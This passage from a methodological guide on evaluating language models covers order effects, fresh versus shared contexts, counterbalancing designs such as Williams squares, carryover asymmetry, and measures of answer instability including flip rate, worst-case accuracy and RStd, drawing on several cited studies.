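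AMEL's comparison adds text to the context, so the shift it measures is not strictly an order effect. The shift becomes an order effect when items share a conversation, because their order then determines which judgements come before each item. Armstrong's experiment with a switched first answer offers one explanation of how earlier judgements can influence later ones.

### Where a 73% drop came from

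As further support for fresh contexts, *AMEL* cites a fall in accuracy of up to 73% after prior context. That figure comes from *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) and applies to one model in one set-up.

The researchers gave six models 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from a benchmark called GPQA Diamond. The questions came either alone or after a history that brought the context to between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. One type of history consisted of solved multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects, such as law and philosophy. The instructions, including the required answer format, appeared either only at the top of the conversation or both at the top and just before the final question. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy was:

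| Model | No history | Instructions at the top only | Instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.2% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.5% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

The 73% is the relative fall in Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy, from 47.6% to 12.8%. Hankache and colleagues read the responses and found that the main problem was formatting. Models often departed from the required format, and the scoring software then failed to recognise their answers, even correct ones. Most of the fall therefore does not reflect worse knowledge of science. Three models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and repeating the instructions restored most of the accuracy.

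The remaining fall in accuracy is 1 to 5 points, depending on the model. Accuracy varied by a similar amount between the three runs of each set-up, so the result for any single model is weak evidence, although accuracy fell in all six. The length of the history alone does not seem to be responsible, because most models scored about as well after shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein* as they did with no history.

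The study tested 2024 models, so the sizes of the drops should not be applied to current ones. But it shows that a formatting failure can change a ranking. With the instructions only at the top, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from third place to last, while Claude 3 Haiku rose from last to third. An evaluator who puts many items in one conversation should therefore repeat the format instructions with each item and report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

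### When a fresh context measures the wrong thing

People often use models in long conversations, where a message may make little sense without the ones before it. The meaning of "Which one would you choose?" depends on the products, budget and objections the user has already mentioned. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, measured how much removing the earlier turns changes the answer.

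Tannenbaum sampled 180 English conversations from a commercial collection and the public PRISM dataset. For each, gpt-5.4-mini answered the user's final message with the full conversation, with no earlier turns, or with a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words. gpt-5.5 then compared the answers without being told which was which. It counted a difference as material only if it could change what the user did, for example through a different recommendation or a refusal.

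The answers with and without the earlier turns differed materially in 44.7% of cases (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%), after weighting to match the mix of eligible conversations. The rate was 68.5% in the commercial conversations and 35.4% in PRISM. Answers based on the full conversation also scored higher on meeting the user's request, averaging 3.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.31.

Some of the 44.7% may be random variation. Tannenbaum generated only one answer for each version, so the study can't show how often answers would differ by chance. Answers generated with the summary differed from the full-conversation answers in 30.8% of cases, 13.9 points fewer. Random variation affects both comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them, which probably comes from the missing information.

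This is a strong argument against testing a system on final messages taken from real conversations. It is not a reason to put 100 unrelated benchmark questions in one conversation, since a self-contained question loses nothing when asked alone. The natural test item for a conversational system is a whole conversation. The evaluator keeps its turns together and starts the next conversation in a fresh context.

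The context should also match what the deployed system would supply. Tannenbaum argues that if the product cuts off old messages or replaces them with a summary, the evaluation should do the same, because otherwise it tests a different system.

An evaluator must then decide where the earlier model replies come from. A fixed script gives every model and condition the same history. Hankache and colleagues used one for consistency, and note that errors would have built up if they had used each model's own answers. Using the model's own replies is closer to real use, but the histories diverge after the first reply, so a later difference between conditions may come from either the condition or the history. Running some conversations both ways shows how much the choice affects the results.

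Evaluators can also test whether the model's earlier replies affect its later answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, compare answers given with the full history to answers given when each earlier reply is replaced with a short placeholder and the user's messages are kept. This separates the influence of the model's own words from that of the information the user supplied. An earlier reply may also affect a later one within a single item if the evaluator asks for an interim judgement before the final one, as in some experiments on legal cases.

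Personality tests are a harder case, because the questions are self-contained but the trait is supposed to appear in conversation. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object to asking each question in isolation, which they call a "Disney World" test because the setting is artificial. They gave seven models a 120-statement questionnaire with and without the earlier questions and answers in the context.

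Shared history generally made the answers more consistent. When the order of the answer options varied across three runs, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer every time to 12% of statements in isolation and 59% with the history. But the history also shifted the personality scores, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and made the scores from Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B sensitive to the order of the questions.

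Sandhan and colleagues attribute the extra consistency to earlier answers acting as demonstrations. If so, a model may be continuing a pattern it happened to start, and its more consistent scores are not necessarily more accurate. Repeatability is therefore a poor reason to prefer a shared conversation. A better reason would be that the evaluation aims to describe a model that has already been talking about itself.

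### Running separate calls over time

Mixing the conditions over time protects a comparison if the provider updates the model during the study. Suppose a model answers Yes to 60% of items before an unannounced update and 66% after it, under both condition A and condition B. If the evaluator runs A before the update and B after it, B appears to raise the rate by 6 points. If half the calls for each condition come before the update and half after, both conditions average 63%.

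Shuffling the full list of calls achieves this approximately. Working through the items one at a time, and sending all of an item's conditions in random order within a few minutes, is more reliable. An update can then fall between the conditions of only a few items. The same applies to different orders of the same prompt, and to fresh and shared contexts if the study compares them.

Interleaving protects the comparison between conditions, but not the overall level. The 63% in the example describes neither version of the model. To detect a change in the model, an evaluator can repeat a small fixed set of prompts throughout the study and check whether the answers shift by more than the noise floor.

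Pinning the version reduces the risk. Some providers offer model names that include a date, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, which Temkit used. Names without a date, such as gpt-5.2 and claude-opus-4-6, may point to a different model later, and Temkit warns that those results may not be exactly reproducible. A dated name does not cover the system prompts, filters and processing that providers can place around the model. The evaluator should save the exact model name, the date and the full request with every answer.

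Careful records also help when a run fails. During Temkit's tests of Qwen3 30B, the disk filled up and two copies of the restarted script ran at once, producing 2,186 duplicate results. The model's shift was statistically significant when Temkit kept the last copy of each result, but not when he kept the first. A unique identifier for each combination of item, condition and repetition would let a script reject duplicates before they enter the data.

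Chat products may carry saved facts, custom instructions or details of past conversations into a new conversation. This could affect answers considerably. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after exposure to 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. Evaluators who use a chat product should switch off memory and personalisation, unless they are testing those features. Those who use an API should check that their software does not attach an earlier conversation or a personal settings file. Tannenbaum, for example, ran a command-line tool in a mode that kept no session and ignored the user's configuration.

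### Matching the design to the claim

The context should contain what the model would be given in the situation the score is meant to describe, and nothing else from the test.

| What the evaluation claims to measure | Design |
|---|---|
| Answers to self-contained questions, or the effect of a condition on them | A fresh context for every item and condition |
| Behaviour in conversations | A fresh context for every conversation, with its own turns kept together |
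| The output of a system that judges items in batches | Batches of the same size and mix as in actual use |
| Carryover, or a close copy of a human experiment with many trials | Shared conversations, in several orders |

By this rule, saving money is not a sufficient reason to share a context. If fresh contexts would be too expensive for the whole test, the evaluator can run a random sample of items twice in fresh contexts and once in batches. Suppose the two fresh runs disagree on 3% of items. If the batched answers also disagree with a fresh run on about 3%, batching has probably done little harm. If they disagree on 15%, the batched score depends heavily on the batching as well as on the items. The evaluator should check each condition separately, because batching can raise scores in one condition and lower them in another while leaving the overall score almost unchanged.

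## Choosing which orders to run

An evaluator has to choose an order for the options, demonstrations or evidence inside each prompt. The conditions also need an order if they share a conversation instead of each getting a fresh context. The same designs work in both cases.

### What a fixed order does to a comparison

Suppose a model diagnoses difficult medical cases (all figures here are illustrative). Condition A contains only the case notes, and condition B adds a line of advice, such as a reminder to consider rare diseases. When each version runs in its own conversation, the model diagnoses 20% of the cases correctly under A and 24% under B, so the advice raises accuracy by 4 points. Now suppose the evaluator puts both versions of each case in one conversation. Whichever version comes second gains 6 points, because the model has already worked through the case.

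| | A (notes only) | B (notes and advice) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 20% | 24% | 4 |
| A, then B | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| B, then A | 26% | 24% | −2 |
| Mean of the two orders | 23% | 27% | 4 |

An evaluator who always runs A first would conclude that the advice raises the score by 10 points, and one who always runs B first would conclude that it lowers the score by 2. Adding more cases doesn't help, because the same condition gains the 6 points every time. Running both orders equally often gives the correct gap of 4, since each condition then gains the 6 points half the time.

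The levels are still wrong, at 23% and 27% instead of 20% and 24%. Counterbalanced results can support a claim about the difference between two conditions even when they don't show how often the model is right when it sees a case only once.

### Four designs for four conditions

Four conditions, A, B, C and D, have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Running all of them, which is called complete counterbalancing, puts each condition in each position six times and directly after each other condition six times. Five conditions have 120 orders, six have 720 and ten have 3,628,800, so evaluators usually need a smaller set.

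A Latin square is a set of orders in which each condition takes each position exactly once. For four conditions it needs only four orders. The simplest kind is cyclic rotation, which moves the first condition to the end each time. A Williams design also balances which condition comes directly before which. The table lists both sets, with the neighbouring pairs in each order:

| Rotation | Neighbours | Williams square | Neighbours |
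|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | AB, BC, CD | ABDC | AB, BD, DC |
| BCDA | BC, CD, DA | BCAD | BC, CA, AD |
| CDAB | CD, DA, AB | CDBA | CD, DB, BA |
| DABC | DA, AB, BC | DACB | DA, AC, CB |

In the rotation, B directly follows A three times, but A never directly follows B. Only four of the 12 possible ordered pairs occur, each three times. In the Williams square, all 12 occur exactly once.

The difference matters when a condition affects whatever comes next. Suppose A raises the result of the next condition by 8 points and the other conditions have no such effect. In the rotation, B follows A in three of the four orders, so the design alone raises B's average by 6 points and leaves C and D unchanged. In the Williams square, B, C and D each follow A once and each gain 2 points, so comparisons among them are fair. A cannot follow itself, so it gains nothing and looks 2 points worse than it should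 compared with the others. Running all 24 orders would leave the same 2-point error.

When the number of conditions is even, a Williams square needs no more orders than a rotation, so there is little reason to prefer the rotation for comparing conditions. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, a 2024 review of medical studies in which each patient receives several treatments in turn, also reports a proof that, among designs that use every condition equally often in every position, those that balance neighbours, as a Williams square does, are optimal for estimating both treatment effects and carryover.

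Evaluators should check the Latin square that their software produces, because not every Latin square balances neighbours. The rotation above is one that does not, although *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a tool for planning experiments, says that a standard Latin square addresses order effects between adjacent trials. *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) counts 24 possible Latin squares for four conditions. Only six of them balance neighbours, so a square picked at random has a one-in-four chance of doing so.

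The six squares differ only in which condition has which letter. *Optimal Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2020) describes an 80-patient trial that used the orders ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA. Swapping the letters C and D turns this set into the Williams square in the table. The evaluator can therefore keep one square and assign the letters to the conditions at random.

Williams squares remain practical for long lists. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 psychotherapy cases. Each prompt listed ten therapeutic frameworks to choose from, in one of the ten orders from a Williams square. They ran each order three times for every case and model, for a total of 7,200 runs.

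Software can also draw a random permutation for each item. Each condition then takes each position equally often on average, but a single run can be uneven. With 100 cases in the two-condition example, shuffling will put A second between 40 and 60 times in about 95% of runs. If A comes second 60 times, its result is 23.6% and B's is 26.4%, so the gap is 2.8 points instead of 4.

An evaluator can avoid this error by using each order in a planned set equally often and assigning the orders to items at random. Shuffling each item's list separately is more useful when the lists differ in length, such as three retrieved documents for one question and eight for another, because no single Latin square fits them all. It also samples many more orders than a Latin square contains.

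### Odd numbers of conditions

To build the first order of a Williams square, an evaluator can write A, then take the remaining letters alternately from the start and the end of the list. With four conditions, this gives A, B, D, C. Replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and D with A, gives the second order. Repeating the replacement gives the other two.

The method works because the steps between neighbours all differ in size. A to B is one place forward, B to D is two, and D to C is three, wrapping from D back to A. Each step size produces four different pairs as the letters change, so the square contains all 12.

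With an odd number of conditions, no starting order has this property. Five conditions would need steps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 places in some sequence. These add up to 10, or two full trips round the five letters, so the last condition would be the same as the first. With four conditions, the steps add up to 6, so the last letter is different from the first.

For three conditions, no other method works either. If one order is ABC, the order that starts with B has to be BAC, because BCA would repeat the pair BC. The order that starts with C then has to be either CAB, which repeats AB, or CBA, which repeats BA.

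The usual solution is to add the reverse of every order, which doubles the number. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, a 2017 paper that summarises Williams's original results, gives the rule as one square for an even number of conditions and two for an odd number. Three conditions therefore need all six orders. Five need ten:

- ABECD, BCADE, CDBEA, DECAB, EADBC
- DCEBA, EDACB, AEBDC, BACED, CBDAE

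Each ordered pair of neighbours occurs twice in this set. The rule has exceptions at larger numbers. *The Spectrum of Group-Based Complete Latin Squares* (2018) reports that single squares with balanced neighbours exist for every composite number, including 9 and 15, although constructing them requires other methods.

### Influence from further back

A Williams design balances only which condition comes directly before each one, but in a conversation, a condition three places back can also influence the answer. The Williams square for four conditions offers some protection against this, because each condition comes somewhere before each other condition in exactly two of the four orders, whereas in the rotation A comes before B in three.

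Larger sets balance more distant influences as well. According to the 2017 paper, when the number of conditions *m* is a prime or a power of a prime, *m*(*m* − 1) orders can balance the influence of any number of preceding conditions, as long as those influences do not interact. Four conditions need 12 orders, for example:

- ABCD, ACDB, ADBC, BADC, BCAD, BDCA
- CABD, CBDA, CDAB, DACB, DBAC, DCBA

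In this set, every ordered pair of conditions appears exactly once in any given two positions. For five conditions, *Roman and Vatican Crossover Designs* (Ollis, 2019) gives a set of only ten orders that extends balance from immediate neighbours to conditions any distance apart.

No small set of orders can balance every possible history. Even with only two conditions that can recur, *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) counts 2^(*t* − 1) carryover effects of each kind at position *t*, or 512 at the tenth position in a conversation. Analysts usually assume that most of these effects are absent or equal. That assumption is doubtful for language models, since the *AMEL* experiments found about the same average shift after 5 earlier judgements as after 50.

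### When the average of both orders is wrong

Counterbalancing gave the right answer in the medical example because going second raised the score by 6 points in both conditions. Suppose instead that A's score rises by 10 points when it follows B, but B's rises by only 2 when it follows A. This is plausible because B's advice stays in the context when the model gets A, whereas A contains nothing that B lacks.

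| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20% | 26% | 6 |
| B, then A | 30% | 24% | −6 |
| Mean of the two orders | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| First-position answers only | 20% | 24% | 4 |

The evaluator runs both orders equally often but still concludes that the advice makes no difference. The first-position answers give the true gap of 4 because nothing from the other condition comes before them.

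Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, state the assumption that fails here. Let *C*(A→B) be the average change in the result for B when A comes first, compared with B alone, and define *C*(B→A) in the same way. Counterbalancing requires symmetric carryover:

*C*(A→B) = *C*(B→A).

The average gap then equals the true gap plus half the difference *C*(A→B) − *C*(B→A). In the first example, both carryover effects are 6 and cancel. In the second, they are 2 and 10, so the average gap is 4 + (2 − 10)/2 = 0. Ho and Min also assume that any change over time, apart from carryover, affects both conditions equally.

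They illustrate the problem with an invented trial of an opioid painkiller. The placebo has almost no effect on patients who take the drug afterwards, but patients who take the drug first suffer withdrawal while on the placebo.

 

In the usual comparison, the withdrawal pain counts against the placebo, so the drug looks more effective than it is. Ho and Min write that the drug would appear to increase pain, but their own formula gives the opposite result.

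One check is to compare the gap among first-position answers with the gap among second-position answers. Ho and Min prove that the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the two. In the second medical example, the gaps are 4 in first position and −4 in second, so they average to 0, but their difference reveals the problem. This check is only partial, because the two gaps can differ by chance or agree because several errors cancel.

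Comparing the two orders does not replace asking each question alone. In the Gallup poll, Gore's lead was almost the same in both orders, but it averaged 10.5 points, well below the 18 that Gallup would have found by asking each respondent about only one of the two men.

If carryover looks asymmetric, the evaluator can keep only the first-position answers. With four conditions, this discards three-quarters of the data, so giving each condition a fresh context from the start is more efficient. Medical researchers often leave a washout period between treatments so that the first can wear off. This would not help with a language model, because the earlier text stays in the context until someone removes it.

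### When an even split hides a fixed answer

Counterbalancing can also make a model that ignores the content look neutral. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) had nine models answer each of 18 two-option dilemmas 40 times, with the options swapped between the letters A and B for half of the answers. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times with each arrangement, so it chose each option half the time, just as a model with no preference would.

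Won and colleagues call this position lock, and count a dilemma as locked when the most common letter is the same in both arrangements. Opus was locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18. A model with no preference would be locked on about 6 by chance, so the 9 locked dilemmas for Claude Sonnet 5 are not clear evidence of a preference.

The result also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. For Opus, the locked share fell from 61% in a command-line product to 39% through the provider's API, and to 22% with reasoning switched on. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items beside any counterbalanced average. An evaluator can do this only if the data include the arrangement that produced each answer.

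### Crossing order with labels and wording

Reversing the order does not separate all the influences on an answer. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave the small model Gemma 4-e4b two conflicting documents. For example, an older guideline might recommend managing a project with Agile, while a newer team update recommends Waterfall. The model might choose Waterfall because that document is newer, because of the document's position, or because of the word "Waterfall" itself.

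Fitch therefore varied both the order of the documents and which word each one recommended. In this illustration, the word "Waterfall" has a built-in advantage of 1.0 in log-odds, the newer document adds 0.8 to the word it recommends, and first position adds 0.3:

| First document | Second document | Log-odds of Waterfall |
|---|---|---|
| Older: Agile | Newer: Waterfall | 1.5 |
| Newer: Waterfall | Older: Agile | 2.1 |
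| Older: Waterfall | Newer: Agile | 0.5 |
| Newer: Agile | Older: Waterfall | −0.1 |

An evaluator who runs only the first two prompts gets an average of 1.8 for Waterfall and may attribute all of it to the newer document. The last two prompts average 0.2, so the true influence of the newer document is half the difference, or 0.8. The same calculation, applied to the prompts where Waterfall comes first and those where it comes second, gives a position effect of 0.3.

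In a pilot without this crossing, word preferences produced an apparent swing of 1.58 in log-odds, about six times the position effect of 0.265 that Fitch measured with the cleanest version of the prompt in the main study. Across ten versions with different headings and wording, the advantage of first position ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, so an evaluator cannot measure the position effect in one template and subtract it from results with another. The design applies elsewhere, but the effect sizes may not, because Fitch tested one model on 13 word pairs from project management.

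Option labels need the same treatment. Kang ran both orders of each question pair with both assignments of the letters A and B to the answers. For one pair, reversing the questions changed the two answer probabilities by a combined 1.56 out of a possible 2 with one assignment, and by 0.05 with the other. An evaluator who used only one assignment could have reported either a very large order effect or almost none. Kang also tested whether the two answers disagreed equally often in both question orders. For 4 of 13 pairs, the result depended on how the letters were assigned.

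The number of prompts needed for full crossing grows quickly with the number of options. Four options have 24 content orders and 24 letter assignments, so full crossing takes 576 prompts per item. Crossing four content orders with four rotations of the letters takes 16. Evaluators who want to average out position and letter preferences without measuring each separately can keep the letters in their usual sequence and reorder only the contents.

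### Assigning orders to items and models

Using one order for all items is the cheapest choice, but it gives each condition the same position every time. There are two better ways to use a Williams square with 100 items and four conditions:

- Each item gets one of the four orders, so that 25 items use each order. This takes 100 conversations and balances positions across the test. It cannot show whether the answer to a particular item depends on order.
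- Each item runs in all four orders. This takes 400 conversations and shows which items change. It also prevents a group of unusually hard items from affecting one order more than the others.

If each item gets only one order, the evaluator should assign the orders at random within each topic or level of difficulty. In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer should also appear equally often in each position.

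Every model should get the same order for the same item. Otherwise, two models' scores may differ partly because one received easier orders. The shared orders also need to be balanced. Suppose models A and B are unsure about the same 40 questions (illustrative figures again), and on these A always chooses the first option and B always chooses the last. If the shared orders put the correct answer first in 16 of these questions and last in 4, A gets 12 more right with no better knowledge. If the correct answer comes first in 10 and last in 10, they tie.

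Some options cannot move freely. "All of the above" has to stay last, which leaves six orders for the other three options, or three if the evaluator rotates them. In "Both A and B", the evaluator needs to replace the letters with the options' contents, for example "both Venus and Mercury". An answer scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" makes sense only forwards or backwards. The evaluator should report items with restricted orders separately, since testing fewer orders gives fewer chances to detect an effect.

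Other material has to stay with a particular source or role. In some of Fitch's prompts, the text included a statement that it came from official guidelines. Fitch kept this text under the matching heading, because moving it to the other document would have cancelled the effect under study. Fitch therefore could not tell from the results how much of the influence came from the heading and how much from the text.

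### Recording the order plan

A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, so that the same program can reproduce the same shuffles. A different software version may produce different shuffles from the same seed, so the evaluator should record both the seed and the actual order and label assignment used for every answer. If the program derives each item's shuffle from both the seed and the item's identifier, removing one item does not change the orders of the rest.

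Kang saved the seeds, the label assignment, the model version and a hash of the chat template with each run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Before their study, Vega-Barbas and colleagues put the reordered list back in its original sequence and confirmed that the result matched the original prompt exactly. This check catches missing items, stray spaces and other accidental changes that could look like order effects.

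### What differs from studies with people

Experiments with people have to limit the number of orders they use. Wang and colleagues point out that complete counterbalancing of four conditions requires a multiple of 24 participants, while a Latin square requires a multiple of four. People also get tired, improve with practice and remember earlier items. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which compared people with reasoning models, divided 60 problems into four groups so that no participant saw the same problem in more than one task. Half of the participants solved problems before grading solutions, and the other half graded first.

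A model does not tire and retains nothing between fresh contexts, so it can answer the same item in all 24 orders. Long conversations can still lower scores for other reasons, such as the model no longer following the required answer format.

Evaluators can also measure carryover that human studies have to make assumptions about. In a counterbalanced study with two conditions, each person gets A then B, or B then A, so researchers never observe how that person would have responded to the second condition without the first. With a model, the evaluator can run A alone, A after B, and A after another copy of A. If A alone gives 20% and A after B gives 30%, the carryover is 10 percentage points. If A after A also gives 30%, the increase comes from making a second attempt, and the content of B may be irrelevant.

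An evaluator can also branch the conversation after the first question. Kang first measured the probability of each answer to that question, then created a separate conversation for each answer. Suppose a model answers Yes to the first question 90% of the time. Its probability of answering Yes to the second question is 70% after a Yes and 20% after a No. The overall probability of a second Yes is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. Ordinary sampling would produce a first answer of No in only about one conversation in ten, while branching lets the evaluator measure the second answer after a No directly. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions reversed.

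Running each item in more orders does not replace testing more items. Running one medical case in 24 orders shows how a model handles that case, not how it would handle 24 different patients, so the error bars must not treat those runs as 24 independent cases.

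## Measuring how much the answers depend on order

Asking each question in a balanced set of orders gives the evaluator several answers to it. The evaluator can use them to measure how often the model is right, how often its choice changes, and whether the changes favour a particular position. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the evaluator needs more than one.

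### The measures, with one example

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each in all four rotations of its options. It is right in every rotation on 60 questions, wrong in every rotation on 15, and right in two rotations on each of the other 25. Let *N* be the number of questions, *m* the number of orders, and *c* the number of orders in which the model gets a given question right.

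| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | sum of *c* over all questions, divided by *N* × *m* | 290/400 = 72.5% |
| Worst-case accuracy | number of questions with *c* = *m*, divided by *N* | 60/100 = 60% |
| Accuracy retention | worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy | 60/72.5 = 0.83 |
| Flip rate | number of questions with more than one chosen answer, divided by *N* | at least 25% |

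The flip rate is at least 25% because the model must have changed its answer on the 25 questions it got right only twice. It could be as high as 40%, since the model may also have switched between wrong options on the 15 questions it always got wrong.

Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested, so it can be lower than the score in the worst single order. In the example, every rotation could score about 72.5% on its own, and the worst-case accuracy would still be 60%.

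Liu and colleagues applied these accuracy measures to ten decision models, which choose from a list of options in a single pass. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, retention ranged from 35.8% to 86.5%. On CLINC150, where the model must identify what a user wants, retention for OpenAI's Decisions API fell from 97.8% with 4 options to 44.2% with all 151.

Part of that fall may come from the measure itself. Liu and colleagues ran as many orders as there were options, so the API had to be right in all 4 orders with the short list and all 151 with the long one. A model with a 99% chance of being right each time, whatever the order, would be right all 4 times on 96% of questions but all 151 times on only 22%. Adding orders can only lower worst-case accuracy and raise the flip rate, so evaluators should report the number of orders with both. A test of only a few orders therefore overstates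 worst-case accuracy over all possible orders.

The pairwise flip rate, which Liu and colleagues also report, is the share of pairs of orders that give different answers, averaged over questions. It does not automatically rise with the number of orders. Four rotations make six pairs. If a model chooses the correct option twice and the same wrong option twice, its answers differ in four of the six. The 25 unstable questions in the example therefore contribute at least 25% × 4/6, or 16.7%, to the pairwise rate, compared with 25% to the ordinary flip rate. The two figures are not interchangeable, although papers may call both a flip rate.

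#### RStd

None of these measures shows whether the model favours a position. RStd does this by comparing accuracy when the correct option is in each position. Let *r*₁ to *r*ₖ be the accuracy with the correct option in positions 1 to *k*, and let *r̄* be their mean. Then

RStd = √( [(*r*₁ − *r̄*)² + … + (*r*ₖ − *r̄*)²] / *k* ).

The example is compatible with very different values, depending on where the correct option stood when the model got the 25 unstable questions right:

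| Right answers on the 25 unstable questions | Accuracy at A | At B | At C | At D | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the correct option is at A or B | 85% | 85% | 60% | 60% | 12.5 |
| Spread almost evenly over the positions | 73% | 73% | 72% | 72% | 0.5 |

Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and the minimum flip rate are the same in both rows.

RStd is most useful when every question appears in every rotation, because accuracy at each position is then measured on the same questions. With a single order, the questions whose correct answer is D may simply be harder. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini score each option in a separate prompt, so the options had no positions, yet the RStd calculated from the canonical order was 3.20. One reason was that 41 questions had a correct answer such as "all of the above", which makes little sense alone, and 37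 of those answers were at D. Leaving out the 41 questions raised accuracy at D from 77.4% to 82.6%.

A low flip rate or RStd does not mean a model is accurate. In another of their tests, GPT-4.1 mini answered without seeing the options, and a program then picked the option with the most similar text. The flip rate and RStd were both zero because the program ignored position, but accuracy was only 46.7%.

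### The noise floor

A model whose answers vary from run to run can have a high flip rate even if order has no effect on it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its usual one 90% of the time. The chance that four answers are not all the same is

1 − (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) = 34%.

The noise floor for four calls is the same whether the evaluator sends four rotations or one order four times. The evaluator can therefore measure it by repeating one order, and use the result as a control for the flip rate.

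The control needs as many calls as the test. In this example, two calls disagree only 18% of the time, so an evaluator who compared four rotations with two repeats would see 34% against 18% and might wrongly attribute the 16-point difference to order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing two calls in the same order with two calls in different orders. It tests three closed models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Reordering changed answers about as often as repeating did for two of the models, and somewhat more often for the third. Flip rates over four rotations would have been weak evidence of an order effect in these models.

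Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate shows whether order has any effect, but it doesn't give the share of questions that order affects. Suppose a model chooses Venus 90% of the time in two rotations and Mercury 90% of the time in the other two. The four rotations disagree 98% of the time, and four repeats of a single rotation disagree 34% of the time. The difference is only 64 points, even though order clearly affects this question.

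Some of the noise can come from the evaluator's software. Kang found that a later version of the software used in the study could generate different text from the same input when it processed several inputs together. Processing them one at a time removed the difference. The repeats should therefore use the same settings as the reordered prompts and run over the same period.

### Accuracy, flip rate and RStd in four models

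Hanna and Feng measured accuracy, flip rate and RStd in two closed models and two small open-weight ones, all at temperature 0. They used 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and the 1,172 school science questions in the ARC-Challenge test set. In the simplest method, which they call Direct, the model reads the question and options and replies with one letter. The table shows accuracy for the canonical order, and flip rate and RStd across all the rotations.

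| Model | MMLU accuracy | Flip rate | RStd | ARC accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 | 77.2% | 29.9% | 2.26 |

RStd measures imbalance between positions, so it can miss other order effects. On MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 has almost no imbalance, yet it changes its answer on more than a fifth of the questions when the options are reordered.

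Hanna and Feng then tried other methods. With reasoning, the model briefly explains its thinking before choosing. In two-stage answering, it first answers without seeing the options, and a second prompt asks it to match that answer to an option. The next table gives the changes in accuracy and flip rate from Direct, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

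| | Reasoning: accuracy | Flip rate | RStd | Two-stage: accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, MMLU | +7.3* | −7.2* | −1.41* | −0.3 | −7.6* | −1.57* |
| Claude, MMLU | +2.3 | −1.1 | +0.27 | −1.4 | −5.8* | +1.03 |
| Qwen, MMLU | +1.0 | +2.5 | +1.30* | −5.8* | +0.5 | +0.93 |
| Llama, MMLU | +6.5* | −1.5 | −4.75* | +0.3 | −5.3* | +3.27* |
| GPT, ARC | +0.3 | −2.3* | −0.06 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.21 |
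| Claude, ARC | −0.3 | +2.6* | −0.05 | −2.0* | +0.9 | +0.07 |
| Qwen, ARC | +1.5* | +0.7 | +1.23* | −5.4* | +5.8* | +1.75* |
| Llama, ARC | +6.4* | +1.3 | −0.89 | −7.3* | +6.3* | +5.29* |

Reasoning usually did not improve all three measures, though it did for GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU. On ARC, for example, it made Qwen more accurate but made its accuracy vary more across positions. Two-stage answering made GPT-4.1 mini much more stable on MMLU without clearly reducing its accuracy, but it made Qwen and Llama worse on every measure on ARC.

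The flip rates for reasoning and two-stage answering are not directly comparable. The models reasoned again for every rotation, but in two-stage answering Hanna and Feng reused the saved first answer and repeated only the matching step, so random variation in the first answer could not cause flips. Llama also ran on a different hosted service for two-stage answering than for direct answering and reasoning, and the researchers could not confirm that the two services were equivalent.

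In rotation voting, the model answers all four rotations of a question, and its most common answer is used as the final one. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points for GPT and Claude, 0.9 to 1.4 for Qwen, and 2.8 to 3.4 for Llama. Only Llama's gain on ARC remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Voting combined with reasoning gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs.

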